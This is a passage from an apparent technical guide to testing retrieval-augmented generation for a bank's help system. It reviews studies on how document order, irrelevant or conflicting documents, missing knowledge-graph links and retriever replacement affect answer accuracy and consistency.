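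An oracle score far above ordinary accuracy is still a useful warning that the system's right answers depend heavily on the conditions, and that changing those conditions will probably make some of them wrong. If the two scores are close, most of the remaining errors occur under every condition tested, so changing the depth or order again is unlikely to help.

### The position of the right document

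Much of the research on document order began with the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether this effect matters in ordinary RAG, using four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers facts of varying popularity.

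In a controlled test, they first moved one relevant passage through a list of five while the other four were mostly harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second, and 82.7% with it last. They then replaced one harmless passage with a highly distracting one, which looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. This lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, more than moving the relevant passage did. The distracting passage did more harm at the end of the list than in the middle, so passages in the favoured positions have more influence on the answer, whether they are relevant or distracting.

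Next, they gave the models the top five passages from a real retriever and reranker, in several orders. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Best-ranked first | Best-ranked last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

None of the planned orders gave significantly different results from a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues also tried placing the top-ranked passages in the positions that had worked best in the controlled test, but this was no better than shuffling. They attribute this to good retrievers ranking both the relevant and the most distracting passages highly, so an order that puts relevant passages in favoured positions will often put distracting ones there too.

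This is good evidence that the bank shouldn't expect rearranging its articles to improve accuracy much. But the comparison covers only average accuracy, so gains and losses on individual questions may have cancelled out.

Some other studies found larger effects. *Stable-RAG* compared the accuracy of several trained models before and after shuffling the documents. One version of Llama-3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 42.1% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, but by only 2.3 points on TriviaQA. *ReFilter* (2026) also found that shuffling lowered the accuracy of ordinary RAG. Training can apparently make a model depend on the usual document order, so a bank that fine-tunes its generator should retest the effect of shuffling afterwards.

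The studies also seem to disagree about the best position for the right document. In the test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked documents first, while the other models did better with them last. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that when the prompt included distracting passages, models answered better if the relevant ones were near the end. *Stable-RAG* found the fewest failures with the right document first.

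Part of the disagreement may come from where the question is. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question after the documents, while *Stable-RAG* put it before them. In both cases, the best place for the right document was next to the question, which meant last for Cuconasu and colleagues and first for *Stable-RAG*. This explanation would also fit most of the models in Cao and colleagues' test, though not GPT-4o or o3-mini. None of these studies moved the question to check, but a bank could do so easily.

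### Testing every order of five documents

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all 120 possible orders of five documents to study how order affects their answers. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who added random letters to prompts.) The prompts were under 1,000 tokens, so any effect of order was not due to long inputs. The temperature was 0.01, which kept random token choice to a minimum.

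In one experiment, they took 1,000 Natural Questions test questions, fixed a gold document in one position, and reordered the other four. The table gives their "perturbation success rate" for Llama-3-8B, which measures how often a change of order led to a wrong answer:

| Position of the gold document | Failures (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8 |
| Second | 71.4 |
| Third | 81.9 |
| Fourth | 85.5 |
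| Fifth | 84.4 |

Even with the gold document first, where the model had the least trouble, reordering the other four led to wrong answers about half the time. In this rate, a question almost certainly counts as a failure if any of its orders gives a wrong answer. The share of all answers that were wrong should be lower, because the same model and retriever answered 45.8% of questions correctly even in an ordinary test, where some questions had no gold document.

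The definition also leaves unclear how Zhang and colleagues treated questions that the model gets wrong in every order. If these count as failures, part of the 50.8% is unrelated to order. They also did not repeat the same order many times to measure how much the answers vary when the order stays the same. The increase from the first position to the fourth is harder to explain this way, since the questions and the model stayed the same. Qwen3 models followed a similar pattern, and the larger ones were less sensitive.

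Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that a model's successive layers produce as they process text. For each of the 120 orders, they recorded the hidden state at each layer just before the model began its answer, then grouped similar ones together. Orders that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but formed separate groups in the later layers, with each group mostly corresponding to one answer.

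To check the groups, Zhang and colleagues picked one answer to represent each group and measured how well it matched the others. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 rose from 69.3% at layer 8 to 83.9% at the final layer. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 77.9% to 87.6%. They conclude that changing the document order makes the model follow different reasoning paths, and they use the groups to train models to be less sensitive to order.

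The hidden states begin to diverge in the middle layers, well before the model produces any text. This is more informative than their separation in the last layer, which is unsurprising because the model chooses the first token of its answer from that layer's hidden state. The grouping shows where the answers separate but doesn't explain why a particular order leads to a wrong answer.

### Order sensitivity in newer models

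Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All of them accept images as well as text, but several of the tests used only text. In one example, a model received the same evidence in three orders when asked to name the film in which Freida Pinto played Usha Vance. It gave three different answers, one of them correct.

For each question, Paruchuri and colleagues chose six orders at random and gave every model the same ones. (Two documents have only two possible orders, so some orders had to repeat.) Their flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the six answers differed from the others. One test reordered short passages and another reordered the ranked documents of a RAG prompt. These are the flip rates in percent for some of the models:

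| Model | Short passages | Ranked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 41 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 72 | 41 |
| Average of all 18 models | 41 | 26 |

Every model changed some answers. Across all the tests, which also covered images and multiple-choice options, more capable models changed fewer answers, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This probably overstates how well capability predicts stability in general, because Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability from the same answers and several models belong to the same family. Some models were exceptions, such as GPT-5.5, whose flip rate for ranked documents equaled the average for all 18 models.

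These rates include run-to-run variation. To estimate it, Paruchuri and colleagues ran two Gemini models six times each at temperature zero with the passages in the same order. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 11% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 20% when it varied. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 15% and 21%. Reordering had an effect on both models, but more than half of each model's flip rate would have remained without it. The other 16 models had no such control, so we don't know how much of their flip rates comes from order.

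The study compares short answers by exact match, which may also raise the rates, because a change from "the US" to "America" could count as a flip. However, the study tested only six of the 120 possible orders of five documents, and testing more orders can only find more flips.

Longer reasoning helped on the medical questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 41% to 28% when its reasoning limit rose from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, though the samples were small, at 50 or 100 questions. Asking the models how sure they were was less useful. In a separate test of seven models, their stated confidence understated their actual risk, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 for GPT-5.4-mini.

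Order can matter even more when sources disagree. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image or recording along with text that contradicted it, and changed only which came first. Putting the image or recording after the text consistently moved answers towards its content. If a bank's customer sends a screenshot that contradicts a help article, the answer may therefore depend on which one the software puts first.

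### Why models can look both robust and sensitive

Cao and colleagues describe models as generally robust to document order, while Zhang and colleagues describe them as highly sensitive. These are the main differences between the order tests:

| Study | Orders per question | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 3 | A change between right and wrong, averaged over questions and depths |
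| Paruchuri and colleagues | 6 | Any change of answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 24 for each gold position | A wrong answer in any order |

Most of the apparent contradiction arises because tests use different numbers of orders, and some count any failure instead of taking an average. Suppose a system answers each question correctly in 114 of the 120 possible orders, so its accuracy is 95%. If a tester picks three orders at random, all three answers will be right for 86% of questions, and the average order robustness will also be about 0.86. The tester will find a failure on 27% of questions with six orders, and on every question with all 120. A tester could therefore reasonably call the same system robust after trying three orders and sensitive after trying all 120.

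Paruchuri and colleagues count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, but Cao and colleagues' measure, order robustness, doesn't include such changes. Order robustness is therefore a poor measure of consistency for a system that gives many wrong answers.

Model size affects order sensitivity too, but it probably explains little of the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues' main results come from two models with 8 billion parameters, and some of the models that scored above 80% in Cao and colleagues' test were no larger. Paruchuri and colleagues used the same measure for small and large models and found flip rates for short passages between 13% and 72%. A bank running its own small model should therefore expect more trouble with order than one renting a leading model, though the leading model may have some too.

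Which result matters more depends on how the order varies in use. If the bank's software always presents the same five articles in the same order, the other 119 possible orders won't affect customers. The bank then needs to test order only before it changes the retriever or reranker, when it can compare the old order with the new one. If the order varies from customer to customer, for example because their wording affects the ranking, an average over typical orders estimates how many customers will get a wrong answer. Where a single wrong answer would be serious, the bank can try every order of the five articles. This takes 120 runs per question, which is practical for a few questions.

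In each case, the bank should run the unchanged order as many times as it runs different orders. If it tries six orders and counts the questions whose answers change at all, but runs the unchanged order only twice, it would underestimate the noise floor.

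## Testing with irrelevant, wrong and conflicting documents

Changing the content of the documents sometimes changes the right answer, so the bank needs both invariance tests and directional tests. Before running them, it has to decide what a good answer would be after each change.

### The expected answer for each change

| Change to the documents | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant document added | Same answer |
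| Fact updated | New answer |
| Evidence removed | Closed-book answer or abstention, depending on policy |
| Conflicting source added | The better source's answer, or a report of the conflict |

Abstention means telling the customer that the answer isn't available. A closed-book answer, which the model gives from memory, may be acceptable for general knowledge, such as what an overdraft is. Abstention is safer for questions about the bank's own rules, because an answer from memory would be correct only by luck.

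A system needs more than one rule for handling conflicting documents. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), the expected response depends on the type of conflict. On a question about how many people have been on the International Space Station, for example, a response fails if it presents the sources' different figures as a debate, because the number grows over time and the lower figures are probably old. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each of its conflict questions with whether a responsible system should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. The bank could decide that a newer article overrides an older one, and that the system should tell the customer when two current articles disagree.

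### One question, four changes

Suppose two systems both answer "30 days" to the question about closing a savings account, and the article in the prompt gives the same period. System A ignores its documents and answers from memory, where it has "30 days" because many banks use that period. System B relies on its documents but sometimes picks the wrong one. The bank makes each change separately, starting from the same five articles:

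| Change | Expected answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an article about closing a credit card, which takes 90 days | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Edit the savings article to 14 days | 14 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| Remove the savings article | Not available | 30 days | Not available |
| Keep the old article and add a newer one that says 14 days | 14 days | 30 days | 14 days |

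A test that rewards only unchanged answers would give System A four out of four and System B zero. But System A gives the expected answer in one case and System B in three.

The bank should report two error rates. The unwanted-change rate is how often the answer changes when it should stay the same, and the missed-change rate is how often it stays the same when it should change. System A has an unwanted-change rate of 0% and a missed-change rate of 100%, and System B has the reverse. Combining the two rates can hide such failures. If the test had 90 irrelevant additions and only 10 updates, System A would pass 90% of it despite missing every update.

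An answer can also change when it should and still be wrong. For example, it might change from "30 days" to "90 days" after the document is edited to say 14 days. The bank should count these cases separately, because the system has responded to the edit but used the wrong information. It should also start from questions that the system answers correctly with the original documents, and repeat some of them unchanged to measure the noise floor.

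### Replacing chunks at random

Muthyam combined two of these changes by giving each retrieved chunk a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random chunk from the collection. The number of chunks stayed the same, so each replacement added irrelevant text and could also remove the evidence. The test used the same 500 SQuAD questions and small generator as Muthyam's chunk-size experiments, with four combinations of chunk size, retrieval depth and reranking.

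Average token F1 fell from 0.548 at 10% noise to 0.485 at 20% and 0.442 at 30%. Across three repeats at 20% noise with different random replacements, F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

Muthyam divides errors into three kinds. In a retrieval failure, no retrieved chunk comes from the right source passage. In a packing failure, the answer is missing from the text that finally goes into the prompt. In a generation failure, the answer is in the prompt but the model still gets the question wrong. The published rates for the first two overlap, because a question with no source passage usually has no answer in its prompt either. Subtracting one from the other gives this rough split, in percent of all questions:

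| Outcome | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 42.1 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Retrieval failure | 28.9 | 36.1 | 43.9 |
| Packing failure only | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Generation failure | 25.1 | 23.1 | 20.2 |

Retrieval failures accounted for all the increase in errors. Generation failures became less common, but only because fewer prompts contained the answer. When a prompt did contain it, the model still failed 37% to 38% of the time at every noise level. The random chunks therefore seem to have done harm mainly by replacing the evidence rather than by distracting the model. This fits Cuconasu and colleagues' finding that a passage has to look relevant to do much damage.

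Much of the decline follows from the test's design. If only one chunk holds the evidence, raising the replacement rate from 10% to 30% lowers the chance that it remains from 90% to 70%, a relative drop of 22%. The share of questions with the right source passage fell by 21%. The scoring also gives no marks when the model replies that the answer was not found, even though Muthyam's prompt told it to do so if the text didn't contain the answer. A bank that wants its system to abstain in such cases should give credit for this reply.

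A bank can measure the effect of an irrelevant article separately from the effect of losing the right one by running two tests. The first adds an irrelevant article while keeping the right one, and the second removes the right one without adding anything.

### RARE's rules for expected behaviour

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer according to what the model knows and what the documents contain. If the model answers a question correctly without documents, it should stay correct whatever documents it receives. If it doesn't, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and reply "no such info" when they don't.

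The questions come from more than 400 recent company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. A language model extracted facts from these documents, linked them into a knowledge graph, and used the graph to write 48,322 questions. The experiments used 6,000 of them, half of which require facts from more than one chunk.

Zeng and colleagues changed the documents in three ways. They deleted the answer from the right chunk, reworded the chunk by translating it into another language and back while keeping the answer, or replaced it with real search results, the top three documents from each of three retrievers. They also changed the questions by adding character errors, swapping or misspelling words, rewriting the grammar, and inserting irrelevant information.

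Let *f*(*q*, *d*) be 1 if the model behaves as expected with question version *q* and document version *d*, and 0 otherwise. Overall robustness is the average over every combination:

$$\frac{1}{|Q||D|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{d\in D} f(q,d)$$

*Q* and *D* include the original versions. Query robustness keeps the right chunk and averages over the altered questions. Document robustness keeps the original question and averages over the altered documents, and retrieval robustness does the same using only the real search results. These are the scores in percent:

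| Model | Overall | Query | Document | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.2 | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 57.5 | 44.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 58.4 | 49.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6 | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 49.8 | 56.3 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
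| GPT-4.1 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |

All nine models did worse with altered documents than with altered questions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that document changes are the consistent weak point, although two models scored even lower with real search results. The comparison also favours the altered questions, because they always came with the right chunk and a misspelling could not affect the search.

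The scores measure how often the models behaved as expected, not how often their answers changed. A model that answers the original question wrongly when given the right chunk will probably get the altered versions wrong too, and each wrong answer lowers its score. GPT-4.1's query robustness of 64.5% therefore doesn't mean that rewording changed 35.5% of its answers.

The instructions to the models also conflict with the scoring rules. Zeng and colleagues told the models to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if the answer wasn't there. But if a model could answer a question without documents, the scoring rules required that answer even after the researchers had deleted it from the chunk. A model that followed the instructions would then lose marks. This conflict may have had little effect, since the models probably couldn't recall many details from recent filings,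 but it shows why the prompt and the scoring have to treat missing evidence the same way.

Marking may have added errors in the other direction, because an answer that didn't match the reference text still counted as correct if its embedding was similar enough. This is a weak check for financial reports, where many answers are numbers.

Models generally did worse on questions that needed several chunks. They did best on the company filings, which use standard terms, and worst on the economic surveys. A robustness score from one kind of document may therefore not apply to a bank's own documents.

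### Misinformation and leading questions

A wrong document is harder to test than an irrelevant one because the model may be unable to tell that it's wrong. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using health questions, many of which have well-established answers. The questions came from two public collections in which expert assessors labelled documents as helpful or harmful based on their relevance, correctness and credibility. The study also used adversarial documents, which a language model produced from the helpful ones by reversing their claims or inserting misleading evidence.

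Amirshahi and colleagues wrote each question in three versions. The neutral version assumes no answer, the consistent version assumes the right one, and the inconsistent version assumes a wrong one. For example, if a remedy doesn't work, the inconsistent version might ask why it works so well. They combined these versions with different types and mixtures of documents, which they gave directly to the models. The experiment tests how models use bad evidence, but not how often a search would find it.

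Adversarial documents made answers agree with the established facts much less often, but including helpful documents as well could preserve the right answers. A realistic test needs both kinds of documents, because testing with only a wrong document may overstate the danger for a system that usually retrieves good ones too.

The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that later safety training may explain this. Another possibility is that the models' training data contained more correct information about COVID-19 than about less publicised topics. Under either explanation, the bank's model is likely to be less resistant to false information about the bank's own rules, which it can't check against its training data.

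The bank should also test leading questions. A customer who asks "Closing my account takes 90 days, doesn't it?" should get the same period as one who asks how long it takes. The bank can ask both versions with the right article alone and then with a wrong article added, to see whether the customer's assumption makes the system more likely to follow the wrong article.

In the worst case, someone deliberately poisons the document store by adding a document meant to cause wrong answers. A help centre that only staff can edit is less exposed to this than a system that also searches public web pages. Some defences have the model answer from each document separately, which limits how much one bad document can affect the result.

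### Relevant documents that disagree

Retrieval scores can't reveal a conflict, because a chunk that says "30 days" and one that says "14 days" are equally relevant to a question about closing an account. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) therefore checks the document collection, the retrieved chunks and the answer separately.

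To check the collection for conflicts, a language model turns each document into short records of a thing, an attribute and a value, such as "savings account, closure period, 30 days". Software groups the records by thing and attribute and flags a conflict when two documents give different values. The collection's score is the share of groups without a conflict. Each record includes its source document, so staff can find conflicting documents before a customer asks about them.

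An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it addresses the question and how well the retrieved text supports it without contradiction. A wrong answer can score 1 if every retrieved chunk contains the same mistake.

González and Díaz built four small collections about physics, medicine, history, geography and biology, and asked the same 25 questions of each. Ten questions were about facts that they had altered in some of the documents. The average scores were:

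| Collection | Documents | Similarity of chunks to question | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 0.871 | 0.984 |
| Clean, plus copies with altered facts | 10 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Badly structured, no altered facts | 5 | 0.846 | 0.932 |
| All of the above, plus documents with both faults | 20 | 0.865 | 0.924 |

The collection with the most relevant chunks had the lowest answer score. The differences in similarity are small compared with the variation between questions, so the ranking by relevance doesn't mean much. More importantly, adding contradictory copies did not lower the similarity score.

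Four questions account for almost nine-tenths of the drop in the answer score between the clean collection and the one with altered copies. In all four, the answer matched the reference, but the retrieved text also contained a contradictory claim. For example, the system correctly gave the height of Aconcagua as 6,961 metres, but another retrieved passage gave 6,400 metres. All four answers would pass an accuracy test. The earlier results on document order suggest that some answers like these could change if the same chunks arrived in a different order, although González and Díaz didn't test this.

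A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. The other six questions about altered facts all scored 1.00, and the paper doesn't establish whether the wrong copies failed to reach the prompt or the judge overlooked them. A question about the date of Louis XVI's execution scored 0.41 in the ten-document collection but 1.00 in the largest collection, which contains the same wrong copies. Each question was run only once, and the same model wrote and judged the answers.

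The check on the collection can also miss conflicts. The model extracted 34 of the 40 known facts that González and Díaz looked for. The software groups records only if their names match, ignoring accents and capitalization, so it would not compare a "closure period" with a "closing time". It would also wrongly flag "two weeks" and "14 days" as a conflict. A bank can use the flags to choose which articles to read, but a lack of flags doesn't prove that its articles agree.

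### Missing and false links in knowledge graphs

In a knowledge graph, the same fact might be a link from "savings account" to "30 days", labelled "closure period". The link may be missing because nobody added it or because the extraction software overlooked it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, tested which missing links do the most harm. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who compared BM25 with dense retrieval.)

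One study tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant facts. It removed up to 30% of the links in each graph in four ways: at random, around the question's subject but not touching the answer, starting with the most common types of relation, or closest to the answer. The question and the reference answer stayed the same. The table gives the loss in F1 for some of the systems, in percentage points. A negative number means the system improved.

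| System | F1 with all links | Random | Around the subject | By relation type | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |

ReaRev and NSM are models trained to answer questions about graphs. KG-GPT and GoG add prompting or planning methods to Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows show language models that received the links as text.

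Removing links near the answer hurt every system most, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing links around the subject often had little effect, but it raised NSM's F1 from 46.7 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that these links can distract a system from the useful ones. Reporting only the average change across the four kinds of removal would hide NSM's 12.1-point loss when links near the answer were removed, because NSM improved on average.

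When links near the answer were removed, the language models that received the links as text lost an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, which probably offered other routes to the answer. The bank's graph may have only one link for each rule, so the bank should expect losses closer to those on the small graphs.

As in Muthyam's test, a system gets no credit for abstaining when its evidence is gone, so some of the loss near the answer may be appropriate caution. The language models are small and date from 2024, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to current models.

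*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) added plausible but false links to graphs in some tests and removed true links in others. Existing methods lost accuracy in both cases, because false links led them away from the right chain of facts and missing links broke the chain. *A2RAG* (2026) deleted parts of a graph but left the original text intact. Searching only the graph then found much less of the evidence, while a method that also went back to the text did better. Both papers compared their own new methods with older ones, so the comparisons may favour the new methods. It seems sensible, though, for a bank to keep the original articles searchable after it builds a graph from them.

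### Natural and constructed errors

The bank can test with its retriever's real errors or construct errors of its own. Real errors are a better guide to what customers experience, because they occur as often in the test as in use, provided the test questions resemble real ones. But it's hard to tell which error caused a wrong answer, because a single search may miss the right article, return an outdated one and add two irrelevant ones.

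When the bank constructs errors, it can change one thing and keep everything else fixed. After allowing for run-to-run variation, it can then attribute a change in the answer to the change in the documents. It can also test events too rare to appear in a sample of real searches. However, the tester decides how common the errors are, so Muthyam's result at 30% noise doesn't mean that real retrievers replace 30% of their chunks with random text.

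Constructed documents can also be too easy or too hard. Random chunks are often so obviously unrelated that a model can ignore them, while real search errors tend to look relevant. An altered copy of an article may be harder to handle than a real conflict if it has no date or other sign that one version is outdated. The bank's old articles would make better test material.

The two kinds of test can show different gaps between the same models. In the *RARE* results, GPT-4.1 scored only 4 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini on document robustness, but 22 points higher with real search results. A bank that looked only at the document score could have concluded that the cheaper model was almost as good.

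The bank can combine the two by estimating how often each problem occurs in real searches and multiplying that by the error rate from the constructed test. If 4% of real questions retrieve two conflicting articles, and the system gives a bad answer in half of the constructed conflicts, then conflicts would cause bad answers to about 2% of questions. If 60% of questions retrieve a misleading article that looks relevant, and such an article causes an error 3% of the time, this would affect another 1.8%, which is almost as many despite the much lower error rate in the constructed test.

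These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the constructed documents resemble real ones. To check the resemblance, staff can read a sample of real searches, label those with missing, misleading or conflicting articles, and compare the error rate for each label with the rate on the matching constructed documents. If real conflicts cause far fewer errors than constructed ones, the constructed articles are probably too hard.

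## Replacing the retriever or the model

A bank usually replaces its retriever or generator because the new one scores better on average. The new retriever can still miss articles that the old one found, and the new generator can give wrong answers to questions that the old one answered correctly.

### How to compare an old and a new component

The bank keeps the questions, chunks, prompt, retrieval depth and settings fixed, and changes only one component. To test a retriever, someone also has to label which articles answer each question. The bank then records whether each version found the right article (for a retriever) or gave the right answer (for a generator). This sorts the questions into the four cells of the outcome table: preserved, broken (negative flips), fixed (positive flips) and unchanged failures.

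If the bank wants to replace both components, it should test each replacement alone and then the two together, because a new generator may perform better or worse with the new retriever's documents.

A new embedding model needs a new index, because its embeddings aren't comparable with the old ones. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice of building a second index while the old one keeps serving customers, checking the new one, and then switching to it. The bank can run its comparison before the switch, but it has to store both indexes until it retires the old one.

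An ordinary retriever usually returns the same list each time, so one search per question is enough, but a generator needs repeated runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, then compared the results with a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the two versions reliably differed, and 25% of the differences they showed were not reliable.

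Finally, someone reads the broken questions and sorts them by topic. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 overall, but in physics about two questions reliably improved for every three that got worse. Updating from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised the overall score by 2.8 points but did more harm than good in law. For a bank switching from BM25 to dense retrieval, questions about form numbers and error codes would be an obvious group to check. The bank should test more questions on any topic that looks bad, since two broken questions out of ten could easily be due to chance.

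### Where the idea of a negative flip comes from

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept of negative flips in image classification. Its example is photo software that gets better on average but starts mislabelling photos it used to get right. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

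Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language tasks such as recognising paraphrases. When they retrained a small language model with a different random seed, accuracy on four tasks changed by less than one point, but the answers to between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test items went from right to wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the idea to generated text such as summaries. They also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake.

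All three papers divide the number of negative flips by the total number of test items. The newer studies below divide it by the number of items that succeeded before the change, which gives a higher rate for the same results.

### Replacing BM25 with a neural retriever

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) tested the effect of replacing BM25 with one of three neural retrievers. BGE-large and E5-large-v2 are dense retrievers. Like BM25, SPLADE matches words, but it uses a language model to weight them and to add related words that the text doesn't contain.

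The test used three public collections. Natural Questions has 3,452 questions and about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has about 5.2 million passages and 7,405 questions that need facts from more than one passage. FiQA has 648 questions about finance and 57,638 passages. A retriever succeeded on a question if its top *k* results included at least one passage labeled as relevant in the collection.

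All three replacements found evidence for more questions than BM25 did, on every collection and at every depth. They also lost some of BM25's successes every time. The table gives the negative-flip rates in percent:

| Collection | Retriever | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE | 37.5 | 12.0 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| | E5 | 28.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
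| | SPLADE | 32.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 10.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| | E5 | 10.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| | SPLADE | 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| FiQA | BGE | 19.4 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| | E5 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| | SPLADE | 18.0 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The highest rate, 37.5%, comes from a replacement that greatly improved retrieval overall. With one passage per question, BM25 found evidence for 517 questions from Natural Questions and BGE found it for 1,225, but BGE missed 194 of the 517 for which BM25 had found evidence.

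The results for E5 on the same collection with ten passages look much better:

| | E5 finds evidence | E5 misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **BM25 finds evidence** | 1,537 | 63 |
| **BM25 misses it** | 1,422 | 430 |

Replacing BM25 with E5 raised coverage, the share of questions with evidence, from 46% (1,600 questions) to 86% (2,959). E5 found evidence for 1,422 of the 1,852 questions where BM25 had failed (76.8%) and missed it for 63 of the 1,600 where BM25 had succeeded (3.9%), a net gain of 1,359 questions. The older papers divide by all 3,452 questions, which would turn the 3.9% into 1.8%. A bank should probably expect a smaller gain on its own articles, because E5's training data included Natural Questions.

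The rates fall as *k* increases, partly because BM25 succeeds on more questions, which increases the denominator. On FiQA, SPLADE broke 25 questions at *k* = 1 and 33 at *k* = 20, but its rate halved from 18.0% to 9.0% because BM25's successes rose from 139 to 365. The bank should therefore look at the number of broken questions as well as the rate.

Almost any change to a retriever would flip some answers, because a passage in tenth place can easily drop to eleventh. Irankhah and Arif estimated this effect by slightly changing BM25's settings, first how much repeated words count and then how strongly it penalises long passages. With ten passages on Natural Questions, the two changes broke 20 and 23 questions, compared with 63 to 97 for the new retrievers. On HotpotQA they broke 9 each, compared with 125 to 156. So most of the losses come from the new retrievers working differently.

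On two of the collections, E5 was more likely to lose questions for which BM25 had ranked the first relevant passage low. On FiQA, it lost 4.3% of the questions for which BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, and 25.0% of those where the first relevant passage was in sixth to tenth place. On Natural Questions the difference was small (3.7% and 4.4%), so a bank can't assume that its old retriever's top results are safe.

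Neither dense retriever was consistently better at keeping BM25's successes. BGE lost more of them than E5 on Natural Questions, and E5 lost more on FiQA. The FiQA difference was statistically significant only at depths of 20 and 50. The bank therefore has to run the comparison on its own articles.

### When a question needs several passages

The low rates on HotpotQA are misleading because a question counts as preserved if the new retriever returns just one relevant passage. For example, a customer might ask which of two accounts has the shorter notice period, and the answer needs one article about each. If the new retriever drops one of the articles, the question still counts as preserved, but the generator can no longer compare the accounts.

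Irankhah and Arif therefore repeated the HotpotQA test, this time requiring every relevant passage. These are the results with ten passages:

| | BM25 successes | Broken by BGE | Broken by E5 | Broken by SPLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant passage | 6,484 | 143 (2.2%) | 156 (2.4%) | 125 (1.9%) |
| Every relevant passage | 2,432 | 334 (13.7%) | 298 (12.3%) | 420 (17.3%) |

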